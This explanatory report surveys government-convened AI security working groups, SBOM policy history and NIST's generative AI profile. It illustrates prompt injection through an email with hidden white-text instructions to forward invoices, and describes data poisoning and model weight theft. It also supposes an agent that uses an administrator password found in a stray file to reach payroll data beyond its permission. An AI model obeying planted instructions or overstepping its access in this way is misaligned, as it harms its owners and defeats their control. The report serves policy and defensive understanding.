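# What voluntary working groups convened by governments have achieved in AI security

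## What these working groups are, and how voluntary guidance gains force

Since 2018 governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have asked companies, academics and civil society organisations to help write guidance on the security of software and, increasingly, of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this work happens in working groups, which here means bodies that a government convenes to write guidance. Nobody has to join one, and nobody has to follow its guidance unless a law or contract requires it. The convenor that comes up most often is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST is a nonregulatory agency, as Reuters noted in *US to launch working group on generative AI, address its risks* (2023), so its documents start out with no legal force. Since 29 September 2026 US agencies have written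 "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI under an executive order. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition, so both names cover the same systems.

Governments set these groups up in five forms:

- An open public group takes anyone who signs up. For its 2023 group on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, NIST asked volunteers to fill in a form and gave them a shared online workspace.
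- A consortium is a working group whose members sign an agreement with the convening agency. In the US that contract is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), and "everyone signs the same one", according to the slides of NIST's *A USAISI Workshop*.
- An operational partnership brings agencies and companies together to share information about live threats and rehearse their responses, and writes guidance along the way. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs one, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative.
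- A drafting group writes a code that a law calls for. The EU's AI Act, its 2024 regulation on AI, calls for a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models, and the European Commission convened a group to draft it.
- A standards committee can act on a government request. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes standards that the Commission has asked for in support of the AI Act.

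These forms overlap. In its slides, NIST traces the US AI Safety Institute's consortium to the agency's experience with the open group on generative AI, and presents it alongside older NIST consortia in biotechnology, including one that characterises benchmark human genomes. The standards committee, JTC 21, fits least well because it does not belong to the Commission. It counts here because the government's request sets its task, and the wording of a request can widen that task. For instance, *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that one recital in the draft request could justify exploring an additional standard for assessing an AI system's effects on fundamental rights.

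Vendors, the companies that sell AI models, AI products or security services for them, also have their own groups. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and a wider set of technology companies started the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024. Both publish guidance that can look much like a government group's, but their members choose the subject, decide who else may join and answer to no convening agency.

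US antitrust law has faced a version of this difference. A 2004 statute shields standards organisations from per se liability (illegality without any inquiry into a practice's actual effects) while they develop standards, but it defines such an organisation by its procedures: openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Contreras (2019) describes a case in which the company NSS sued AMTSO, a body that sets standards for testing anti-malware products. AMTSO, through its member Symantec, asked the court to dismiss the per se claims under that statute. In June 2019 the Justice Department stepped in to argue that whether AMTSO qualified was a question of fact, so a group of vendors could not qualify just by calling itself a standards organisation. The five procedures are also a fair test for government groups, since an agency can invite everyone to take part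 and still control what gets written.

Pledges by chief executives are even further removed from working-group guidance. The heads of six AI companies agreed to one with the White House in September 2026, with no announced means of enforcement, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Signatories make promises about their own conduct, so an engineer at another firm usually finds little in a pledge to apply.

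### What AI security covers

The guidance covers both attacks on AI systems and cases where AI systems exceed their permissions. Four kinds of problem recur in it.

A model learns from examples, so an attacker can corrupt it by poisoning its training data. Someone might add doctored photographs to a public image collection, each showing a stop sign with a small yellow sticker and labeled "speed limit". A car whose camera system learned from that collection may then misread any stop sign with such a sticker but behave normally otherwise, which makes the fault hard to find by ordinary testing.

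In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, and the system follows them. The attacker needs no access to the system's training. For example, an email might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to a certain address. The recipient would not notice it, but an AI assistant that summarises the inbox would read it and might forward the invoices.

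Theft of model weights is closer to ordinary burglary. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model. An employee could leave with a copy on a drive of a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and the owner could not switch that copy off.

The last kind involves agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with real tools and accounts. Suppose a company tells an agent to tidy up its customer database. The agent finds an administrator's password in a stray file and uses it to open the payroll system, which has some of the addresses missing from the database. The agent has exceeded its permitted access while doing roughly what its task called for, without any attack from outside.

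Existing security practice covers part of this, since companies have long known how to lock up valuable files and limit what an account can open. It works poorly against prompt injection, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. This is a large part of why general cybersecurity guidance was not enough and governments convened new groups.

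Policy documents often blur the distinction between protecting AI systems and defending other systems against attackers who use AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The working groups have mostly dealt with protecting AI systems, though the two subjects have become harder to separate as agents have grown more capable.

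### Degrees of force

A working group's voluntary text is not binding when it is published, meaning that nobody can enforce it by law or contract against someone who does not comply. It can later become partly or fully binding without any change to its wording, and it can have different force for different organisations at the same time.

| Degree of force | Who gives it | What happens to an organisation that ignores the text |
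|---|---|---|
| Cited | A regulator, a law or another guide mentions the text | Nothing |
| Required by a buyer | A customer writes the text into a contract | It loses the sale or, after signing, breaches the contract |
| Accepted as a legal defence | A legislature protects those who follow a named document from liability | It loses that protection, but breaks no law by this alone |
| Presumption of conformity | The EU recognises a standard as matching a legal duty | It must show by other means that it meets the duty |
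| Made a duty | A law or regulation orders compliance with the text | It faces a penalty |

Purchasing is often the fastest of these routes, since one large customer can write the guidance into its contracts without a legislature. It is also easy to undo, because the customer can drop the clause from the next year's contract.

A legal defence and a presumption of conformity differ in who has to prove what. A company that pleads a defence must generally show that it followed the named document. Under a presumption, the authorities assume that a company following a recognised standard meets the matching legal duty unless somebody shows otherwise. A company may still ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, but this tends to be slower and more expensive, so most companies in a market can end up following a standard that is legally optional. The AI Act gives the EU code for general-purpose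 models slightly less force. Companies may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only recognised standards carry the presumption.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that standards bodies issue mostly voluntary texts, which can become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation. The US Congress has also told federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so is impractical or conflicts with other law, and a government circular tells them to prefer such standards to ones the government writes for itself. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), which quotes both rules, has an interest in them because it runs its own standards process.

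The preference in these rules does not extend to NIST's own guidelines, because they come from the government. The agency now prepares "zero drafts", which it described in May 2026 as preliminary drafts of standards, as thorough as possible, that it will submit to the private standards process. If a private body adopts one, a text that began in a NIST group could come back to federal agencies as a standard they have to use by default. But standardisation is slow, which *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* considers a particular problem for a technology that moves as fast as AI, and NIST cannot decide what the private body does to the draft.

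Guidance that gains legal force does not necessarily become more demanding, because a law can adopt vague text without making it more precise. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its broad requirements into concrete obligations, and that companies still have significant discretion over how to interpret and carry out those obligations.

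### Traces of vendor influence

Vendors belong in these groups because they have the models, the records of attacks and many of the engineers who understand either. Guidance written without them would probably be worse. Outsiders want to know whether a text favours vendors' commercial interests, but they rarely attend the meetings, so they have to judge from the evidence left by the drafting process.

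*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that industry representatives have significant influence in standards bodies, while civil society and consumer advocates often go unheard. This imbalance matters more under the AI Act because, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, the Act relies unusually heavily on standards and codes compared with earlier EU frameworks and gives industry a substantial part in shaping both. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explain that each member organisation must name everyone who contributes, even informally, in its cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), but this list is of little help to the public. The same agreement limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to one fixed paragraph, and they must send any outside article to NIST for clearance.

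Written comments on drafts leave a better record than live sessions, provided that the agency publishes them. On 24 November 2026 NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft on measuring how much AI help improves what people can do, and gave the public until 22 February to respond. A company with a policy department can meet that deadline more easily than a charity with two staff. Live sessions are open to more people, but spoken remarks are difficult to trace to a sentence in the final text. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST, opened its working sessions on AI and cybersecurity to the public, with a limit of 500 participants. It asked participants to watch a recorded introduction beforehand, which at least gave newcomers and regulars the same starting point.

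Changes between drafts look like the strongest evidence, but they are easy to misread. Although the executive order of June 2026 is not a working-group text, it illustrates the method of comparing drafts well. Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) that the signed version asks for a month's access to advanced models before publication, while an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The shorter period plainly suits developers, but comparing the two versions cannot establish who asked for it or whether a month is enough.

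Working groups sometimes weaken a draft for good reasons. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how an open group, not convened by a government, extended a standard format for listing software components to cover AI models and datasets. Early drafts tried to record every conceivable detail of an AI system, and practitioners objected each time. Most organisations did not keep such detailed records, so a standard that required them would have gone unused, and the group cut the requirements back. From outside, this would look like vendors watering down a text. Telling the two apart requires knowing the reasons given at the time and having some idea of whether those who objected could reasonably have complied.

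Funding and premises also influence a working group's guidance. When NIST (2023) called for members for its AI consortium, it expected them to contribute expertise, models, data or products, as well as infrastructure and space for researchers, workshops and conferences. A large cloud company already has all of this to offer. These contributions affect which systems the group can test and whose staff are present during drafting, though they do not let a member dictate the text. Standards bodies also have a financial interest, since they earn royalties on the standards they sell. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* cites government AI institutes' independence from this income as an advantage.

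### Members, output and uptake

Output means finished documents. Uptake means evidence that organisations use a document, such as a contract clause, an auditor's checklist, or a company's account of which controls it changed as a result. Publication, downloads and press releases welcoming the guidance do not count. A group has stalled if it has passed its own announced date without finishing a document, or if its convenor has closed it down. This test is somewhat lenient towards groups that never announce a date, since they count as stalled only if they are closed down.

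Membership figures don't show how much work a group does. NIST says its AI consortium has brought together more than 280 organisations, but in late July 2026 it told members that it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August. Growth in membership doesn't necessarily mean more work either. It mostly reflects demand for places, because NIST said in May that it would admit qualified applicants on a first-come, first-served basis. The total also counts a firm that lends a test environment the same as a firm whose delegate never speaks.

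The membership count is also a poor guide to how widely the guidance is used. NIST's rules cover what members must sign, whom they must name and what they may say in public, but do not require them to apply the resulting guidance. A company may join to see the guidance early or to argue against it, and then use none of it, while a company that has never heard of the group may build its whole security programme on the finished text.

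## 2018–2026: Software bills of materials, from working group to purchasing rule and back

Before governments convened working groups on AI, a US agency ran one on the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Text from the group's weekly conference calls became part of federal purchasing policy. Security agencies now want similar lists for AI models and their training data.

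### What an SBOM is for

Most programs include components that other people wrote, and a buyer usually sees only the finished product. When researchers find a flaw in a component, many of its users don't know they have that component. This happened in December 2021 with Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to write their logs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a line of specially written text. Organisations had to search their systems and question their suppliers to find out which products contained Log4j. Anyone who held an SBOM for each product could have searched those lists instead.

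Suppose a fictional firm, Alder Software, sells a payroll program. The program prints payslips with a bought-in component called ReportKit, and ReportKit uses Log4j. The Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) set seven data fields as the minimum for each component. With those fields, Alder's SBOM might look like this:

| Minimum field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
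|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier name | Alder Software | Birch Tools | Apache Software Foundation |
| Component name | Alder Payroll | ReportKit | log4j-core |
| Version | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.14.1 |
| Other unique identifiers | None | None | pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1 |
| Dependency relationship | Contains ReportKit | Contains log4j-core | Further dependencies unknown |
| Author of SBOM data | Alder Software | Alder Software | Alder Software |
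| Timestamp | 1 November 2021, 09:00 UTC | 1 November 2021, 09:00 UTC | 1 November 2021, 09:00 UTC |

A customer's security tool can match the third entry against a public database of vulnerabilities and flag the payroll program within minutes. If Alder had listed only the components it uses directly, the list would have stopped at ReportKit and the customer would have found nothing. The third entry includes the word "unknown" because the Commerce Department told authors to distinguish a component that has no further dependencies from one whose dependencies they haven't traced. It also told readers to assume by default that the data is incomplete.

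A match does not prove that the product is in danger, since ReportKit may never call the faulty part of Log4j. An SBOM is also little help when attackers tamper with the tools that build the software. The Department of Commerce acknowledged that several recent high-profile attacks had worked this way.

### How the NTIA groups worked

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which is part of the Commerce Department, like NIST, convened the working group. NTIA had already run two similar processes, on vulnerability disclosure and on security updates for connected devices. It held the first meeting on software components on 19 July 2018. According to NTIA's *Software Component Transparency*, the opening speakers came from Oracle, Siemens Healthineers, the software company PTC, the security-testing firm Veracode, the New York Presbyterian hospital system and CERT/CC,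 a centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities. Anyone could take part by sending an email.

The participants split into four groups. One worked out what an SBOM should contain, another collected examples of how organisations used them, and a third compared existing data formats. The fourth had device manufacturers and hospitals test SBOMs on real medical devices. Each group had two or three volunteer co-chairs and met weekly or every two weeks, and all the participants met every three or four months. NTIA arranged the meetings and the participants wrote the documents. NTIA also announced that it would judge the process by how widely the software world put the findings into practice, which was an unusually demanding test.

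The medical trial brought together hospitals and device makers, which had argued over who should be liable for security breaches, according to Nextgov's *NTIA to Host Proof-of-Concept Summit in Software Transparency Effort* (2020). Allan Friedman, who ran the process at NTIA, told Nextgov that earlier attempts had failed because "no one was asking for it, so no one was supplying it". In the trial, each side could learn what the other would use or could provide.

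By November 2019 the four groups had each finished a document: a definition of a minimum viable SBOM, an account of its benefits, a survey of formats and a report on the medical trial. NTIA then reorganised the groups for a second round, in which they drafted guidance on naming components and sharing SBOMs, planned a translator between formats and prepared a larger medical trial. In early 2021 the agency held information sessions for electricity companies, using lessons from the healthcare and car industries. The documents were still entirely voluntary.

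### What vendors resisted and won

On 12 May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity, which gave the Commerce Department 60 days to publish the minimum elements of an SBOM. On 2 June, NTIA's *Software Bill of Materials Elements and Considerations* (2021) requested comments on a preliminary list based on the groups' three years of open drafting, and gave the public 15 days, until 17 June, to respond. NTIA received about 88 comments and interviewed 32 federal officials, and the department published the final list on 12 July.

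Vendors with a policy staff managed it. The trade association BSA, whose members then included Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce, Oracle and PTC, submitted one of the comments. People from Oracle and PTC had spoken at NTIA's first meeting, so the industry's position reached the agency through both the groups and the comments. The table compares the requests in BSA (2021) with the July 2021 text and its replacement, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

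| Issue | BSA, June 2021 | Department of Commerce, July 2021 | CISA, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Too many levels make an SBOM less useful | At minimum, list the top-level components | List all components, including indirect ones |
| Cloud software | Recognise that SBOMs do not currently work for it | Providers should state that they keep an SBOM internally | The fields apply, but how often to deliver an SBOM remains open |
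| Publication | Do not require it | Suppliers may limit access to customers | Suppliers may limit access, but customers must be able to use the data in their tools |
| Harmless matches | State that a listed flaw may not be exploitable | Says so, and recommends a separate notice for such cases | Recommends security advisories for the same purpose |

BSA got most of what it wanted in 2021, and some of its points were sound. On the problem of harmless matches, it cited research on Java, Ruby and Python, which found that under 5% of products containing a vulnerable library were themselves vulnerable. The figure came from Chris Wysopal, another speaker at the first meeting, whose company, Veracode, sells tools that test for such vulnerabilities. Even if the true share were several times higher, an agency that treated every match as an emergency would waste much of its effort. Cloud software was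 also a real difficulty, because providers may change it daily and each change makes the SBOM out of date. The concession on depth harmed buyers more, as the payroll example suggests.

The change to the hash requirement is harder to attribute. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so a buyer can use it to check that a component is genuine. NTIA included the hash among the baseline fields it proposed in June, but by July it was only a recommendation. BSA's letter does not object to it. The department explained that some tools have no access to the original file and so cannot compute its hash, and that different ways of packaging the same software produce different hashes. Inside Cybersecurity reported that another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, had argued more generally that an SBOM should reflect established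 practice. The final text follows that principle by leaving out elements that most organisations could not yet provide.

The department also told buyers to tolerate occasional honest mistakes, but not "intentional obfuscation or willful ignorance". It stated that the list created no new federal requirements; agencies needed instructions from the White House for those.

### The purchasing memoranda

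The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issued the instructions on 14 September 2022. Its *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), known as M-22-18, allowed agencies to use third-party software only from producers who attested that they followed secure development practices drawn from NIST guidance. A producer that could not attest to every practice could still sell its software if it documented how it was reducing the risk and how it planned to close the gap.

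Under the memorandum, an agency "may" require an SBOM when inviting bids, depending on how critical the software was. If it did, the supplier had to use one of the data formats in NTIA's July 2021 document or in later CISA guidance. NTIA's work therefore bound suppliers only where an agency chose to require an SBOM. In 2023 OMB reaffirmed the policy in a second memorandum, M-23-16, and gave agencies more time to collect attestations, according to Industrial Cyber's *OMB memo reaffirms secure software development practices, extends timelines for attestation collection*.

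The Biden administration then tried to make the attestation more permanent by writing it into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for government purchasing. The Trump administration withdrew that plan, which many in the industry took as a sign of what was coming, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded both memoranda. OMB director Russell Vought called the earlier process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

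Even the industry disagrees about the burden. SAFECode, an association of software companies that promotes secure development, "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome", wrote its executive director, Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. He complained instead that the form covered only a subset of NIST's practices. A company with a mature security programme would follow those practices anyway. Smaller suppliers without one may well have found the form harder, and they are the suppliers an agency would most want to know about.

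For SBOMs, the legal change was modest. Agencies lost a uniform rule about format, but they may still write contracts that require a producer to supply a current SBOM on request. OMB pointed them to CISA's draft list of August 2025 and to a framework for listing hardware components, and it left the old attestation form available to any agency that wants it. The new memorandum is stricter than the 2021 text on cloud software. Under it, an agency that adopts such a contract term should require a cloud provider to hand over an SBOM of the live production environment, whereas a provider could previously just state that it kept one. The rescission mainly removed the pressure for every agency to do the same thing, so a supplier may now face several different contract terms, or none.

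Congress went further for medical devices in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit an SBOM when they seek approval for a new device. The January 2026 memorandum does not affect that requirement. The medical trial plausibly helped lead to it, since participants in the NTIA process were also helping the Food and Drug Administration draft guidelines, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *NTIA software transparency work to inform FDA, NIST initiatives*.

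### A longer list, and a European duty

CISA took over the list from NTIA and replaced it on 29 July 2026, together with 17 other US and foreign agencies. The minimum grew from seven fields to 17. The additions include the component's hash and the method of computing it, the component's licence, a digital signature by the SBOM's author, and whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the software was built. CISA said tools had improved enough since 2021 for buyers to demand more. For the same reason, it dropped the clause on tolerating mistakes, and organisations may now count errors against a supplier when weighing its risks.

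This time a vendor objection to the hash is on record. BSA accepted in its *Response to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's Request for Comment* that hashes are useful, but found it unclear which file a producer should hash. The 2025 draft had mentioned only the software component. The final version specifies the executable file and lets an author without access to that file mark the value as unknown. CISA received more than 90 comments, according to HSToday's *CISA Updates Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Strengthen Supply Chain Security*, so BSA may not have been alone in raising the issue. The objection made the requirement clearer, and the hash field stayed in.

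Like its predecessor, the 2026 list creates no new requirements. The EU is making SBOMs mandatory through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products sold there, whoever buys them. The EU adopted the act on 23 October 2024, and it entered into force on 10 December that year. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers must start including an SBOM in each product's technical documentation. The UK has also turned a voluntary text into law, its security code for consumer devices.

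The EU duty is stronger than the American option in reach and penalties. A manufacturer that breaches the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the duty requires less content than CISA now recommends. The SBOM must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, the same minimum that the Commerce Department accepted in 2021, and the manufacturer does not have to publish it. In the payroll example, Alder could meet that minimum by listing ReportKit and leaving out Log4j. The regulation does not incorporate NTIA's list, and the European Commission can specify the format and elements later. Commission staff contributed to the 2026 document, but with an express note that it does not interpret EU law. Following CISA's list therefore gives a company a good start on its European paperwork but does not create a presumption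 that it has complied.

### SBOMs for AI

An ordinary SBOM for an AI product lists its software libraries and reveals little about the model. A carmaker that buys a camera system cannot tell from that list whether the supplier trained the model on the image collection described in the previous section, which contains doctored photographs of stop signs. If the SBOM also named the training datasets, the carmaker could search for the collection as soon as someone reported the problem. Someone would still have to discover the poisoning first, as with flaws in software libraries.

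CISA had already argued in 2023 that because AI is software, SBOMs should include models and their data, as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). A group within CISA's SBOM community, the successor to NTIA's open process, later worked out the main uses for SBOMs that cover AI. Starting with uses makes sense because an organisation checking a model's licence needs different information from one looking for poisoned data.

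Governments wrote the field list. In June 2025 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025; BSI is Germany's federal cybersecurity office, not the trade association BSA), which grouped the possible contents into clusters and left the details for later. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) filled them in between August 2025 and February 2026 and released the result on 12 May 2026. According to *G7*, a note by the French agency ANSSI, the Italian and German agencies negotiated the text. In 2018, by contrast, manufacturers and their customers did the drafting while the government took minutes.

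According to TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*, the seven clusters cover the SBOM document itself, the AI system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. Most of the fields that an ordinary SBOM lacks concern origins. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) highlights a model's lineage and training, and a dataset's provenance and sensitivity. There are also fields for defences against prompt injection and other attacks designed to mislead a model. Lineage matters because many companies adapt models that others trained, and a fault in the original can carry over into the adapted version.

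These fields supplement the general list, and in late 2026 they remain voluntary. CISA applied its July list to AI software without adding any of them. It referred readers to the G7 document and named AI as one of four areas that need more work. A federal agency could write the G7 fields into a contract, although OMB's January memorandum predates them. Suppliers without detailed records may struggle to fill in the fields, as the open group from the previous section found with its own format.

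### Uptake and quality

It is hard to measure how many organisations use SBOMs. CISA cites growing adoption as a reason for its longer list but gives no figure. M-22-18 did not require agencies to count the contracts in which they asked for an SBOM, so federal purchasing, which gave NTIA's text its force, produced few figures on adoption. Counting SBOMs on the internet would not measure use either, because GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, can generate one for a project whether or not anybody reads it.

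Researchers have paid more attention to quality, and they often use the 2021 fields to measure it. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) used them to assess GitHub's SBOMs for 10,000 code repositories, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages, and compared the results with those of other widely used tools. But a complete SBOM can still be wrong. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) treats compliance with the standard as the foundation and accuracy as the quality that makes an SBOM useful for security decisions. Alder could fill in all seven fields but give the wrong version of Log4j, leading customers who searched the list to conclude that they were safe.

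Some of the errors come from the records that SBOM tools read. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes an automated check of more than 381,000 packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python components. Only 24% declared their licence in the form prescribed by SPDX, one of the two main SBOM formats. Another 23% had no licence information, and about 2% returned errors. Roughly half recorded a licence in some other way, which a person could often interpret but a machine might not. The study examined packages, not the SBOMs of finished products, and a missing licence is mainly a legal problem. But CISA made the licence a minimum field in July 2026, and Python is the main language of AI development, so many suppliers of AI software will have to write "unknown" in that field or research the answer by hand.

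CISA's new list does not include a test of whether an SBOM is accurate or complete, and the agency put such checks outside the document's scope. A signature proves only who issued an SBOM and that nobody has altered it since. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* highlights this gap. CISA suggests that buyers look for missing components themselves, with tools that analyse the finished program. A large agency can run such tools on important purchases, but a small hospital probably can't and will have to trust the list its supplier sends.

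## 2021–2024: NIST's risk framework and its open group on generative AI

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill. It gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023. In July 2024 it added a companion document on generative AI, with help from an open group of more than 2,500 members. Security is a small part of both documents. Several state laws have since cited one or the other.

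### How NIST wrote the framework

NIST began work on its risk framework with a public request for information in July 2021. It published a concept paper that December, a first full draft in March 2022 and a second in August, and held three public workshops. NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. One of its lists of commenters, apparently from the 2021 round, includes Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mozilla, the hospital and insurance group Kaiser Permanente and H&A Luxury Group. NIST wrote the framework itself and took comments from others, whereas participants in the SBOM process had written the documents themselves.

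The framework divides the work into four functions. The inbox assistant from the first section, which an attacker could trick into forwarding invoices, shows what each involves:

- **Govern**: the company decides who answers for the assistant, which rules apply to it and how much risk is acceptable.
- **Map**: it works out what the assistant is for, which files and accounts it can reach, and whom it could harm.
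- **Measure**: it tests the assistant for those harms and tracks the results.
- **Manage**: it decides whether to fix, restrict, accept or switch off what it found, and prepares for incidents.

Under these functions NIST listed 72 subcategories, each a sentence describing a desired outcome. Govern 1.1, for example, is that the organisation understands, manages and documents its legal obligations on AI. Each organisation decides how to achieve these outcomes and how much risk to tolerate.

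Only one of the framework's 72 subcategories, Measure 2.7, has security as its stated subject. It calls for the organisation to evaluate and document the "security and resilience" of its AI system. "Secure and resilient" is also one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with others such as fairness and privacy. The short passage on it mentions data poisoning, the theft of models and inputs designed to mislead a model, and refers readers to NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance. Relying on that guidance was reasonable in 2021, but it left a gap because the guidance did not cover prompt injection.

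### The open group

NIST announced its Generative AI Public Working Group on 22 June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and volunteers had until 9 July to sign up. The group's first goal was to help write a profile, a NIST document that adapts a general framework to one technology or sector. Its second was to support NIST's work on testing, including the agency's part in an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Its longer-term goal was to look for ways to use generative AI in health, the environment and climate policy. The Commerce Department said in April 2024 that the group had more than 2,500 members, but working on the profile was optional, so this is not the number who contributed to it.

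NIST used the shared workspace to collect members' views on the risks and how to address them. NIST thanked the community as a whole in the finished profile and named only the group's leads and eight NIST staff members and guest researchers, so readers cannot tell from it which company's employees made which suggestions.

NIST limited the group to four subjects:

- governance, meaning an organisation's own rules and responsibilities for AI;
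- content provenance, the record of where a text, image or recording came from and who changed it, for instance through a watermark in AI-generated pictures;
- testing before a system goes into use;
- disclosure of incidents.

None of these is specifically about security. Testing can include simulated attacks and an incident can be a break-in, so both involved some security, but nobody in the group had the job of working out how to secure a generative AI system.

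The choice of subjects affected the security guidance in odd ways. The April 2024 draft listed 25 actions under Measure 2.7, the security subcategory, and 12 of them mention provenance. One was to count the users who had finished training on the security of content provenance. The final version lists nine actions there, four of which still mention provenance, including a survey of how satisfied users are with AI-generated content. That survey would not show a company whether an outsider could copy its model.

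In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a deadline for the group's work by telling NIST to produce a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. NIST also asked the public for information and had received 202 comments by February, according to Axios' *AI standards please, tech industry tells NIST* (2024). NIST's *Generative AI* (2023) explains that the agency combined these responses with the group's work in one draft. NIST released the draft on 29 April and accepted comments until 2 June. It published the final version on the day of the deadline, less than eight weeks after comments closed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but this did not by itself withdraw the profile, which is a voluntary document that NIST issued in its own name.

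In the April version, NIST described the group's work as "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative". In the July version, it dropped "consensus-driven". Consensus is one of the five procedures that US law expects of a standards organisation, as the first section explained. The July description is more accurate, because NIST consulted the members and then decided what to write.

### What the profile contains

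The final profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024), describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Five concern what a system produces: confidently stated falsehoods, violent or hateful content, sexual abuse imagery, disinformation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another five are risks to privacy and intellectual property, bias, environmental damage, and unhealthy reliance on AI. The remaining two concern information security and the "value chain", which is the supply of models, data and software from other companies. For the value chain, NIST's suggestions include asking suppliers for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a piece of software.

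The information security risk covers two subjects that the first section treated separately. Generative AI can help people attack other systems, and it is itself a new target. NIST noted that language models could already find some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. It warned that skilled attackers might build AI assistants to help them avoid detection and gain wider access once inside a network.

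The profile also covers attacks on AI systems themselves, including direct and indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker types malicious instructions into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker plants them in material that the system is likely to retrieve, as with the invoice email. Researchers had already used the indirect form to steal data and run malicious code on other people's machines. The profile devotes a paragraph to data poisoning and warns that someone can learn undisclosed details of a commercial model just by sending it queries. More generally, NIST concluded that conventional cybersecurity practices "may need to adapt or evolve".

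After describing the risks, NIST's generative AI profile lists 212 suggested actions under 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. About a quarter are tagged "information security". The profile mentions the theft of model weights in its definition of the information security risk and again in a list of threats to assess. That list's only reference to AI agents is the phrase "autonomous agents".

Suppose the firm with the inbox assistant is worried about prompt injection and turns to the profile for guidance. It searches the tables for the information security tag and finds action MS-2.7-007, the seventh under Measure 2.7. The action is to conduct red-teaming, a structured exercise in which testers try to make a system fail, and to check how well the system resists prompt injection, data poisoning and several other attacks. A line below the table lists the kinds of work involved, including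 deployment, testing and day-to-day operation. The firm assigns the exercise to its security team and the people who run its email.

The testers hide instructions in 200 emails, and the assistant follows the instructions in six. Other actions in the profile then apply. Under Govern 1.3, the firm should have set a minimum standard for approving a system. Under Measure 4.2, it should document how the results affected the decision to launch, and under Measure 2.7, it should measure how often it carries out the fixes recommended after its security checks.

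NIST's generative AI profile does not specify how many attacks to try, how skilled the testers should be or whether a failure rate of 3% is acceptable. Given the same test results, one firm could launch an assistant and another could cancel it, and both could truthfully report that they had followed the profile. NIST left this flexibility partly to accommodate very different businesses, but it is a weakness in a document that a court or a customer might use to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

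### From 466 actions to 212

The April draft, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), had more than twice as many actions. The table gives the number of entries in each version.

| Part of the profile | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 122 | 58 | 52% |
| Map | 79 | 39 | 51% |
| Measure | 191 | 72 | 62% |
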